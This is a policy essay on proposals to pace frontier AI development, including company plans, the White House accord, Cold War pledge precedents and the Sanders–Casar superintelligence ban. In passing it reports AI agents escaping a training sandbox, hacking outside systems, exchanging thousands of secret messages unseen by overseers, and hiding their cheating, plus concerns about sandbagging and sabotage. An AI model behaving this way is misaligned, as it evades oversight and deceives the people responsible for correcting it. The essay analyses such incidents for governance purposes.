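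The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools for "automated AI development", meaning the use of AI systems to build AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause but wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party's support. Some employees individually went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive.

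Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. His involvement helps explain why the letter drew broad support and why it was cautiously worded. If a government did everything the signatories asked, it would be able to slow AI down but would not yet have decided to do so.

In September Amodei proposed a more definite plan in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Democratic governments and industry would then govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

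Anthropic took the first step by itself and has begun working with embedded evaluators. Since the evaluators can see inside only one company, this does not reassure either Anthropic or OpenAI about the other. But it lets outsiders learn, before anyone writes rules for every company, what an inspector would need to see.

OpenAI also slowed down on its own that month. After an agent escaped a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from other systems, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". This is the company's account, as reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The pause suggests that a company can stop alone for a short time, at least when its own security has just failed. It is poor evidence that a company would stop for a year when nothing had visibly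 gone wrong.

### Amodei's outline for a law

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, moved from a call for cooperation to an outline for American legislation. He proposed that the law should require:

- risk assessments, which should no longer depend on a company's goodwill;
- testing and auditing by outsiders;
- embedded evaluators inside the companies;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
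- a way of pacing the frontier as a whole.

The speed limit is the most novel of these. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Evaluators could use that time to check, for instance, whether the model hides some of its abilities or sabotages certain kinds of work. Even if building a successor took no time, a company could take only about six such steps a year with a 60-day wait, or about four with a 90-day wait. The rule would slow the growth of capabilities but set no upper limit on them, and a few large steps could still produce large gains.

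It would also let time run out before the evaluators had solved a problem. The remaining safeguard is Amodei's proposal that the government should have the power to block risky training. If the company had to show that a training run was safe, that power could work much like a pledge's control condition. If the government had to show that the run was dangerous, most runs would go ahead, because evidence about an untrained model is scarce. Anthropic's leaked draft bill took the second approach, requiring the government to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court.

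Amodei rejects a general halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build AI safely. This is a kind of control condition, but Anthropic alone would judge whether it had failed, and the judges would be people who founded the company on the belief that AI could be built safely.

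Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for the plan outside Anthropic, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. The charge fits the plan's audits and evaluators better than its compulsory wait. Audits and evaluators cost a small laboratory proportionately more than they cost Anthropic, which could protect Anthropic from newcomers. A compulsory wait would fall first on whichever company was ahead and would give its rivals time to catch up. Congress may soon be more receptive to the plan. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democrats will control both chambers from January, although Trump could still veto a bill.

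### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that keeping people in control justifies both continuing to build AI and limiting how far superintelligence may outstrip people. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but say that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control by building it. They also say that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

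They set out two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Where the first threshold is set should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

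OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The company calls it its "closest approximation of model IQ". Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. A model that gave the correct next word a one-in-ten chance every time would score 10. Pachocki had proposed the idea the week before and published OpenAI's own scores.

Perplexity suits a limit on development better than most tests do, because a company can calculate it while a model is still in training, but it has serious gaps. A thousand copies of a model working together can do far more than one copy, yet their perplexity is the same. Tools and later training can make a model good at hacking without improving its perplexity. Companies would have to test on the same text and keep it out of their training data, because a model predicts text unusually well if it has already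 seen it. It is also unclear how to state a limit "relative to people" in terms of perplexity, since models probably predict text better than people do already but still fail at some things that people find easy.

Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Stephen Downes, a writer on education technology, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits in his commentary *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026). That goes a little too far, because a rule that demanded proof of safeguards at a known threshold would be a real constraint. But OpenAI has proposed such a rule without specifying the threshold. It left a similar gap in 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*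 that decisions about the most powerful systems needed "strong public oversight", but admitted that they did not yet know how to design the mechanism.

### The White House accord

The only arrangement the companies have signed is weaker than any of these proposals. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House accord, whose title uses "Super Intelligence" in Trump's broad sense. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

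Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
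3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer applies during training, so the accord covers development as well as release. None of the layers sets a point at which a company must stop. A company could train a superintelligence, monitor it, audit it and report on it to the board without violating the accord. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves open whether the four steps will become law.

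Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball noted at the time in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would name an overseer within days (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). On 4 October he announced an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force has since taken on the follow-up to the accord.

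The accord had no deadlines for two months, until the task force met the six companies on 3 December and set some. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each company must form its internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, with no penalty for missing the date. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

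That order is awkward because the companies will choose their auditors before agreeing on the standards to audit against. The accord also leaves open who may call themselves an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, and a working auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that without rules, careless firms could undercut careful ones. Both sell audits and would gain from rules that favour established firms. Their concern is still reasonable, since a company that picks and pays its own examiner can pick a lenient one. Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, but AI auditors have no equivalent.

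### What speaks for starting with the companies

The signatories can argue that they know the technology best, since they have the models, the training records and most of the people who understand them. Trump made a version of this argument when he said it would be hard for an outsider to "get into these models". A regulator starting from nothing would need months to recruit staff who could interpret a training run, and might still depend on the companies to explain it.

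They can also argue that voluntary commitments move faster than legislation. If the companies meet the December deadline, all six will have an external auditor about three months after signing. Congress is at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that technical progress has "rendered obsolete" the principles its own AI task force laid out. Voluntary arrangements can change as the technology does, whereas a statute that named today's tests might be out of date by the time it took effect. If a pledge came later, the government would already have working controls and evaluators who knew the companies.

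The argument that companies know their own systems best is weaker than it sounds. Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A New York Times investigation published on the day of the accord found that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI knew of the risks, but commercial pressure seems to have kept it from acting. According to Nolan, several outside experts believed that the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's own safety policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI has not confirmed whether it did. The company wrote the threshold and decides when a model has reached it, a weakness shared by every promise of this kind.

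Investors' expectations make this weakness worse. The day after the signing, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Altman had postponed OpenAI's own flotation until the company could make "confident safety decisions", which counts in his favour. But an executive who has promised investors such growth would find it very hard to announce a two-year halt, and about 40% of the American stock market now depends on the same expectations.

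Amodei and Zuckerberg, who both signed the accord, called it only "a start". Sacks seemed to treat the matter as settled, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put "so much faith in self-policing" when the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as the models improve.

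Safe Superintelligence did not sign the accord, although its investor Nvidia did. Microsoft, which has its own superintelligence team, did not sign either, and neither did Alibaba or any other Chinese developer. In the payoff table, each company's reward for slowing down depends on what the others do, so every serious developer outside the accord reduces that reward for the signatories. A statute could cover Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence but not Alibaba's work in China, which is why Amodei also wants coordination with Beijing. On the day of the accord, Trump gave that idea little support, asking why he would want to do anything with China when the United States was ahead.

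### The antitrust problem

Even companies that sincerely want to pace themselves face a legal problem, because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products looks very much like a cartel. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

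The case looks weak if it rests on public statements alone. American courts generally want evidence that rivals actually agreed, not just that they said similar things at the same time. Antitrust law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would limit competition, and much of what the executives said was a request of that kind. A private deal to delay the next generation of models would have much less protection, so the suit poses the greatest risk to forms of pacing that involve the government least.

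In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption would be hard to confine, because executives allowed to discuss when to release a model could easily start discussing what to charge for it. Regulators could tell companies that sharing test results is safe and agreeing on launch dates is not, but the legality of a collective slowdown would remain in doubt. Legislation avoids this problem, because a company that waits 90 days to comply with a statute has made no agreement with its rivals.

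### Building it more slowly

None of these proposals is a promise not to build superintelligence. Under the accord, a company may build anything if it keeps the prescribed checks. The July signatories asked for the ability to slow down. Amodei wants to slow down now, and the blocking power he proposes could stop a particular training run, but he expects development to continue and thinks it should.

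OpenAI's wording comes closest to a pledge not to build superintelligence. Its phrase "would rather never build" is stronger than anything a government has said, and its demand for safeguards before each step resembles the control condition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. But the Statement starts from a prohibition, while Altman and Brockman want to limit how far superintelligence outstrips people. Their position assumes that somebody will build it and leaves society to decide later how large the gap should be.

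Slower development could still help a great deal. If engineers needed five more years to learn how to control a superintelligence, and pacing delayed its arrival from 2028 to 2031, they would have most of that time but would still be too late. If they needed only two years, the same delay would be enough. A fixed waiting period depends on guessing correctly how long engineers need, but a pledge not to build superintelligence until they can control it does not.

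OpenAI's scheme might become something like a pledge if its first threshold came early. People could lose the ability to monitor models long before any model is superintelligent, and a rule that stopped development at that point until monitoring recovered would also delay superintelligence. For that to happen, someone would have to set the threshold, and someone other than the companies would have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

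## The view that a government should pledge first and legislate later

A government could promise to hold back superintelligence before deciding who sets the threshold or judges the safeguards, and write the rules for companies later. The main attraction is speed. President John F. Kennedy decided in late May 1963 to give a speech about nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union, and in that speech, on 10 June, he promised that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, while OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher in about fifteen months.

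A head of government can make a pledge without a vote in the legislature. Other states can copy a short declaration more easily than a statute written for another country's courts. The pledge also gives the public a standard for judging what the government does next. If ministers pledged restraint and then subsidised a data centre for self-improving AI, critics could quote the pledge, and reformers in parliament could ask ministers to vote for what they had promised.

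Max Tegmark's comparison with child labour rests on similar reasoning, but he made it in defence of the *Statement on Superintelligence*. He was not proposing that a president should act before Congress, and his institute also wants licensing laws. Senator Sanders would pass a statute without a pledge first. The July letter's signatories wanted the tools for slowing down in place before any decision to use them. The fullest arguments for pledging first come from the Cold War.

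### Osgood's small steps and Schelling's clear lines

The American psychologist Charles Osgood set out his theory in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He saw the arms race as a spiral in which each side's threats provoked the other's, while at the negotiating table each waited for the other to concede first. He wanted one side to start "an arms race in reverse", and called the method graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reprints his ground rules, and the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) explains how large the steps should be. In practice, a government would proceed as follows:

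1. It publicly announces a conciliatory step before taking it, and says that the step belongs to a deliberate policy of reducing tension.
2. It invites the other side to respond, but leaves the form of the response open.
3. It takes the step, which should be small and reversible enough not to endanger its security, yet large enough to convince a suspicious opponent that something has changed.
4. It keeps taking steps for a considerable time, in different fields and places that the opponent can't predict, even if no response comes at first.
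5. It takes greater risks if the other side reciprocates, and can reverse its steps if the other side does not.

A government following Osgood on AI might announce that its own laboratories will stop work on self-improving systems in March, and then stop the work on schedule. In June it might invite foreign scientists to visit those laboratories, whatever its rivals had done by then. It would not risk its lead until a rival had made a comparable move. Osgood insisted that the government must be sincere, because allies and enemies would soon notice if it was not.

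In *Arms Control without Treaties?* (1998), George Bunn, a former arms control negotiator, and the historian David Holloway compared GRIT with two alternatives. In tit-for-tat, a government makes one cooperative move and then copies whatever its rival does. In conditional reciprocity, it says from the start that it will hold back only if the rival does something specific in return. Bunn and Holloway report that statistical studies favour GRIT over tit-for-tat, because a single gesture with no request attached rarely overcomes the inertia of the other side's bureaucracy. In the Cold War cases they reviewed themselves, conditional reciprocity worked best. This supports making a pledge conditional on what rivals do, rather than pledging regardless.

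The economist Thomas Schelling made a different case for acting without a treaty in a 1960 essay, republished as *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005). The United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without signing anything. Schelling argued that the arrangement held because each side expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. Since the same expectation is mainly what enforces a signed treaty, a government might get much of a treaty's benefit without one. It could "do it and dare the other side to do likewise", and the two sides would not have to trust each other.

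Schelling also argued for speed. He wrote that by the time negotiators agree on exactly which weapons to allow, new evidence may show that their scheme rests on a mistake. Anyone trying to define dangerous AI in a treaty would face the same problem.

But an informal limit has to be simple, because nobody has written down the details and the other side must recognise the limit from what it sees. Schelling thought a halt to all nuclear tests would last longer than one in which each side chose its own permitted sizes and altitudes. Superintelligence makes a poor limit by this standard, because AI systems approach it gradually. A promise that no AI system will build its successor without human approval would be clearer, although companies already hand so much of their research to AI that this limit is becoming less clear too.

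The arrangement that Schelling admired broke down the year after he wrote. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, after a confrontation over Berlin, and cited France's tests, which had begun in 1960, as justification. Kennedy soon resumed American tests. Outsiders can undermine an informal bargain between two powers, and in AI the outsider could as easily be a company as a country.

### Kennedy's test pledge of 1963

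By the spring of 1963, negotiators had worked on a nuclear test ban for eight years and were deadlocked over on-site inspections. The Cuban missile crisis had nearly led to nuclear war the previous October. In his speech *American University Commencement* (Kennedy, 1963), President Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, adding, "We will not be the first to resume." He called this "no substitute for a formal binding treaty", but hoped it would help him get one.

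A treaty followed Kennedy's speech within eight weeks. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy’s “Strategy of Peace” Speech*, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a crisis hotline ten days after the speech, and on 25 July they and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Their foreign ministers signed the treaty on 5 August. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American negotiator on 26 July that the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

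The pledge's part in this is harder to judge. Kennedy announced in the same speech that high-level talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow, so the talks would have happened anyway. Neither side had tested in the atmosphere since 1962, which made the promise easy to keep. But Khrushchev accepted a limited ban after the speech, which Bunn and Holloway call a major concession. The pledge probably made an agreement easier to reach, but the two governments might have reached one without it.

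The episode is also weaker support for Osgood than his admirers suggest. According to the Belfer Center article, Kennedy knew Osgood's book, but Clinton St. Quarterly reports that his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, did not hear of GRIT until long afterwards and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Both accounts could be true. Either way, the test promise was conditional, as Kennedy would have resumed testing if the Soviet Union had.

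Other gestures followed, including cuts in the production of material for nuclear weapons, but by autumn the thaw was slowing. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought the Soviets had responded too well for Washington's comfort, because they began to offer initiatives of their own, which the Americans had to match or else harm relations.

### The anti-satellite pledge of 2022

In a destructive direct-ascent test, a country destroys a satellite with a missile launched from Earth. Russia did this in November 2021 and left more than 1,800 trackable pieces of debris in orbit. On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris committed the United States not to conduct such tests and called on other nations to do the same, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022).

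Canada joined the US moratorium on destructive anti-satellite missile tests in May 2022, followed by New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). In December the UN General Assembly passed a resolution urging every state to make the commitment, with 155 votes in favour, nine against and nine abstentions (SpaceNews, 2023). By January 2025, 37 countries had followed the United States, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* (2025).

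Only four countries have ever carried out such a test, and the other three, Russia, China and India, had not joined. Russia and China voted against the UN resolution, and India abstained. The 37 countries that followed had therefore given up something they had never done. If a pledge on superintelligence spread in the same way, dozens of countries without a frontier developer might sign while China stayed out.

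Russia complained that the commitment did not define anti-satellite weapons or tests and had no means of verification, and called instead for a binding treaty (Russian Foreign Ministry, 2022). Russia had just destroyed a satellite, so the complaint served its interests, but it was also partly right. Ball makes much the same objection to the Statement.

The United States gave up little by making the pledge. Astronomy's *U.S. pledges not to destroy its own satellites with missile tests* pointed out that the country had not run such a test since 2008. The Defense Department strongly supported the pledge because debris endangers American satellites too. The pledge was also narrow, leaving the United States free to develop anti-satellite missiles and even to use them in a war. CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026) reported that the United States acknowledged in September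 2026 that it was operating weapons in orbit. Operating those weapons did not breach the pledge either.

### When companies do the building

Kennedy and Harris both promised that the government would not do something only the government did. Federal agencies exploded the bombs and the armed forces fired the missiles, so a president could keep the promise by giving an order. Kennedy hid the contents of his speech from the Pentagon and the State Department until the last moment in case they tried to stop it, but they had to comply once he had given it.

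If a president surprised OpenAI or Meta with such a pledge, the companies could go on training their models unless an existing law let the government stop them. The announcement would also have warned them to start lobbying. A government can pledge quickly because it can leave opponents out of the decision, but if it needs a law to carry out the pledge, it will face the same opponents in the legislature.

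The usual political argument for pledging first also doesn't fit the United States at present. Bunn and Holloway recommended informal steps in 1998 because two presidents wanted arms control and their legislatures were blocking it. From January, Democrats will control Congress, while Trump opposes restraint, and a president unwilling to sign a bill is unlikely to make the pledge. The argument fits better in a country whose leader is willing but lacks the votes in the legislature.

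Foreign governments would have reason to doubt a pledge that changed nothing in practice. Bunn and Holloway define reciprocal measures as "actions (not just words)", and a pledge covering private companies does not qualify until the government takes action on those companies. Even actions may not be enough. Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men between 1953 and 1961, and the Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda. Beijing would find it much easier to dismiss an American pledge while OpenAI kept building data centres.

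Part of the case for pledging first still holds. A government can promise things within its control, such as restraining its own laboratories and armed forces or introducing a bill by a certain date. The pledge would give voters a standard for judging later decisions. It might also influence companies before any law existed, if investors believed one was coming.

Britain's promise to end the sale of new petrol and diesel cars is an example of a pledge that led to a law. In 2017 the government set a date of 2040, and in 2020 it brought the date forward to 2030. Carmakers planned around the promise although no statute prohibited the cars. In September 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, moved the date to 2035 in a speech, and Ford complained that the change undermined the consistency it needed. The following January a law took effect that required manufacturers to sell a rising share of zero-emission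 cars, starting at 22%. That was six and a half years after the pledge, and in the meantime the government could change the date with a speech.

Carmakers also had something else to sell. OpenAI could still sell weaker models if a pledge held up its most ambitious plans, but Safe Superintelligence has no other product. By January 2025, 54 private companies from 17 countries had signed a statement supporting the anti-satellite pledge. Debris threatens their satellites, so they gained from the government's restraint, whereas a frontier developer that backed a pledge on superintelligence would be giving up its own project.

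### Whether a pledge leads to a law or replaces one

The main objection is that an early pledge can replace the law it was supposed to lead to. Ministers get credit when they announce the pledge, the public assumes somebody has dealt with the problem, and the harder work of legislating never happens.

The anti-satellite pledge is the obvious evidence for this. Four and a half years after Harris's speech, the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* noted that American restraint "has never become statute". There is no treaty either. *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026) describes UN talks that began 2025 with arguments about procedure, while states remained split over whether to adopt a binding treaty or voluntary measures. But that split is decades old, and Congress was not about to pass a law on anti-satellite tests in 2022, so the pledge's failure to produce a law does not show that it prevented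 one.

The 1963 test ban may be a better example of a partial success that weakened the demand for more. It left underground testing legal, and Clinton St. Quarterly published a complaint that the treaty in the end legitimised testing. Once people no longer worried daily about radioactive fallout from American and Soviet tests, campaigners had lost their most persuasive argument. States did not conclude a treaty against all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has never come into force.

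Informal restraint has often come before a treaty. Bunn and Holloway list the seven most important Cold War attempts at such restraint, and four were followed by a treaty that covered at least part of the same subject. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union declared in 1963 that they would not put weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty made that binding in 1967. The list leaves out minor attempts, many of which may have failed, so four in seven probably overstates how often a treaty follows.

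One of the other three is the best evidence that a pledge can help reformers at home. In 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons in space, and Mikhail Gorbachev later renewed the Soviet halt on testing them. The Reagan administration responded with a test in 1985. The next year Congress cut off money for American tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union held back, and it kept some version of that restriction until 1995. A Chinese pledge on superintelligence might give the new Congress a similar opening, although Congress could not stop most training runs by withholding money, as it did with the missile tests, because it does not pay for them.

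Kennedy's success and the failure of the earlier moratorium also suggest that a pledge is more likely to become binding when each side can detect violations without inspections. Both pledges accompanied talks on a test ban. In the earlier talks, the two sides wanted to ban all tests but could not agree on inspections. In 1963 they left out underground tests and banned only those that each could detect from outside. A pledge on superintelligence looks more like the earlier attempt, because governments have not agreed on how to recognise a forbidden training run, let alone how to inspect one.

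A government can make it harder for the pledge to replace a law by linking the two from the start, as Kennedy did when he announced his promise and the Moscow talks in the same speech. For AI, that would mean naming the bill and the month the government will introduce it. The White House accord sets no date for a law.

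## The view that a pledge needs a law binding the companies

Even a pledge that names a bill leaves the companies free until the bill becomes law. Some lawmakers and campaigners therefore think the law matters more than the promise. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. A government that pledges not to allow superintelligence is promising an outcome: nobody under its jurisdiction will build one until people can reliably control it.
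2. Private companies determine that outcome, because they own the models and decide what to train next.
3. A government can promise what other people will do only if it can make them do it.
4. A speech does not oblige a company to do anything. A law does, if the government enforces it.
5. The pledge is therefore only as good as the government's hold on the companies.

Step 4 needs a qualification, because governments already have some powers over AI companies. A government that could keep its pledge using those powers would not need a new statute, but it would have to name the power it would use, and that power would have to cover training as well as release.

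Chemical weapons are a useful precedent, because private firms make many of the relevant chemicals. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, agreeing to let international inspectors into private plants. In 1998 Congress passed the law that required the plants to admit them, and inspections of American industry began in 2000. For three years the United States had a binding treaty duty that it could not fully carry out. A pledge would be weaker than a treaty, and the firms it covered would have much more to lose than chemical makers did.

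The companies' own promises also support this view. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quoted Meta's promise to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The office said that none of them had taken meaningful steps to back up their promises. OpenAI did pause training after the July breach, so the criticism is unfair to it, but OpenAI alone decided when to stop and when to start again.

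### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. They cited the July breach, in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. Sanders and Casar released the full text on 23 September. The bill had no number then, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), but the Senate version is now S. 5493.

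The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains. Reason and Roll Call between them name five:

- automating AI research or greatly accelerating it;
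- getting around restrictions to hack into computers;
- helping people to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions.

Because the ban covers deployment inside a company, a developer could not keep a forbidden model for its own researchers.

Work on the most advanced systems would stop at once. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would apply to any system whose training takes 10²⁵ or more operations (individual computer calculations). It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could easily manipulate these conditions. Every department has vacancies, so a president hostile to AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one friendly to AI could fill them with industry allies and end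 the pause with lenient rules.

After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public deployment. The department would monitor systems throughout their life, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and, if necessary, supervise the destruction of a superintelligence. Supervising that destruction is the least convincing part of the scheme. The sponsors want a ban because people might be unable to control a superintelligence, and officials who couldn't control one might not be able to destroy it either.

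Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face dissolution by the government, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Dissolution would wipe out shareholders and put thousands of people out of work, and a government might hesitate to do that to a company on which much of the stock market depends. The companies would know this, so a smaller penalty that officials were willing to use might deter them more.

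Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. That seems the right standard for this offence, since hardly anyone will set out to build something uncontrollable, and the danger comes from people who see the risk and carry on. The standard would be harsh, though, if people couldn't tell what the law forbade.

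The bill would also make it American policy to prevent superintelligence everywhere, through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. The new department would pursue those agreements with the State Department, but the bill's domestic rules would apply whatever other countries did.

Some employees of the companies back the bill. In Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't be playing such games. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the current path. Others who share their fears are more cautious about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence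 seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

The bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in early January, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Democratic one. Even if it passes there, the president could veto it.

### Writing superintelligence into a law

Anyone defining superintelligence has to decide how much better than people a system must be, which people to compare it with, and at how many tasks. The *Statement on Superintelligence* sets a high bar on all three. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a much lower one. A system would qualify if it could "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so.

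Today's best models probably pass that test, depending on what "human" means. They do at least as well as a typical adult in a broad range of fields, including mathematics, programming, translation, legal research and medical questions, but would still fall short of the best specialists in many of them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported that on the day of the announcement OpenAI released its Astra model, which Greg Brockman, the company's president, said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Since AGI usually means AI that matches people at most cognitive work, a government that believed Brockman would have had to ban Astra as soon as it was released.

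The text unveiled three weeks later seems stricter. Stan reports that a superintelligence must beat human performance in most domains or tasks, so equalling people would no longer be enough. This definition is still much looser than the Statement's, because a system could beat people at 60% of tasks, do very badly at the other 40%, and still count as a superintelligence.

The bill's alternative definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This describes the danger people fear, and a model that was poor at diplomacy or cooking could still meet it. But nobody can safely test for that ability directly. Inspectors would have to infer it from smaller tests, such as whether a model can break into networks or hide its plans, and experts would disagree about how much those tests prove.

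Another Senate bill uses a similar phrase with much milder consequences. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI in September 2025, and their bill has been in committee since. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the programme would have to assess systems that could match or exceed human cognition across most domains. A loose definition does little harm in this bill because a model included by mistake would only have to be tested, whereas under the Sanders bill the people who built it could go to prison.

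| Text | How much better than people? | Which people? | How many tasks? | Does it cover today's best models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Greatly | All | Essentially all | No |
| Sponsors' summary, 3 September | Equal is enough | Unspecified | A broad range | Yes, if the comparison is with a typical adult |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 23 September | Better | Unspecified | Most | Arguable |
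| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Equal is enough | Unspecified | Most | Probably, if the comparison is with a typical adult |

The precursor traits make the mismatch worse. As Reason notes, the sponsors said in September that existing models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, and both abilities are on the list. OpenAI's agents also tried to hide their cheating in July, which looks like deception. Read literally, the clause would outlaw the leading models now on sale. It would also leave the new department with few advanced systems to charter, unless companies could remove the forbidden abilities. The sponsors expect the department to supervise such removals, but removing the ability to hack from a model that writes software well might be very hard, since both skills draw on much the same knowledge.

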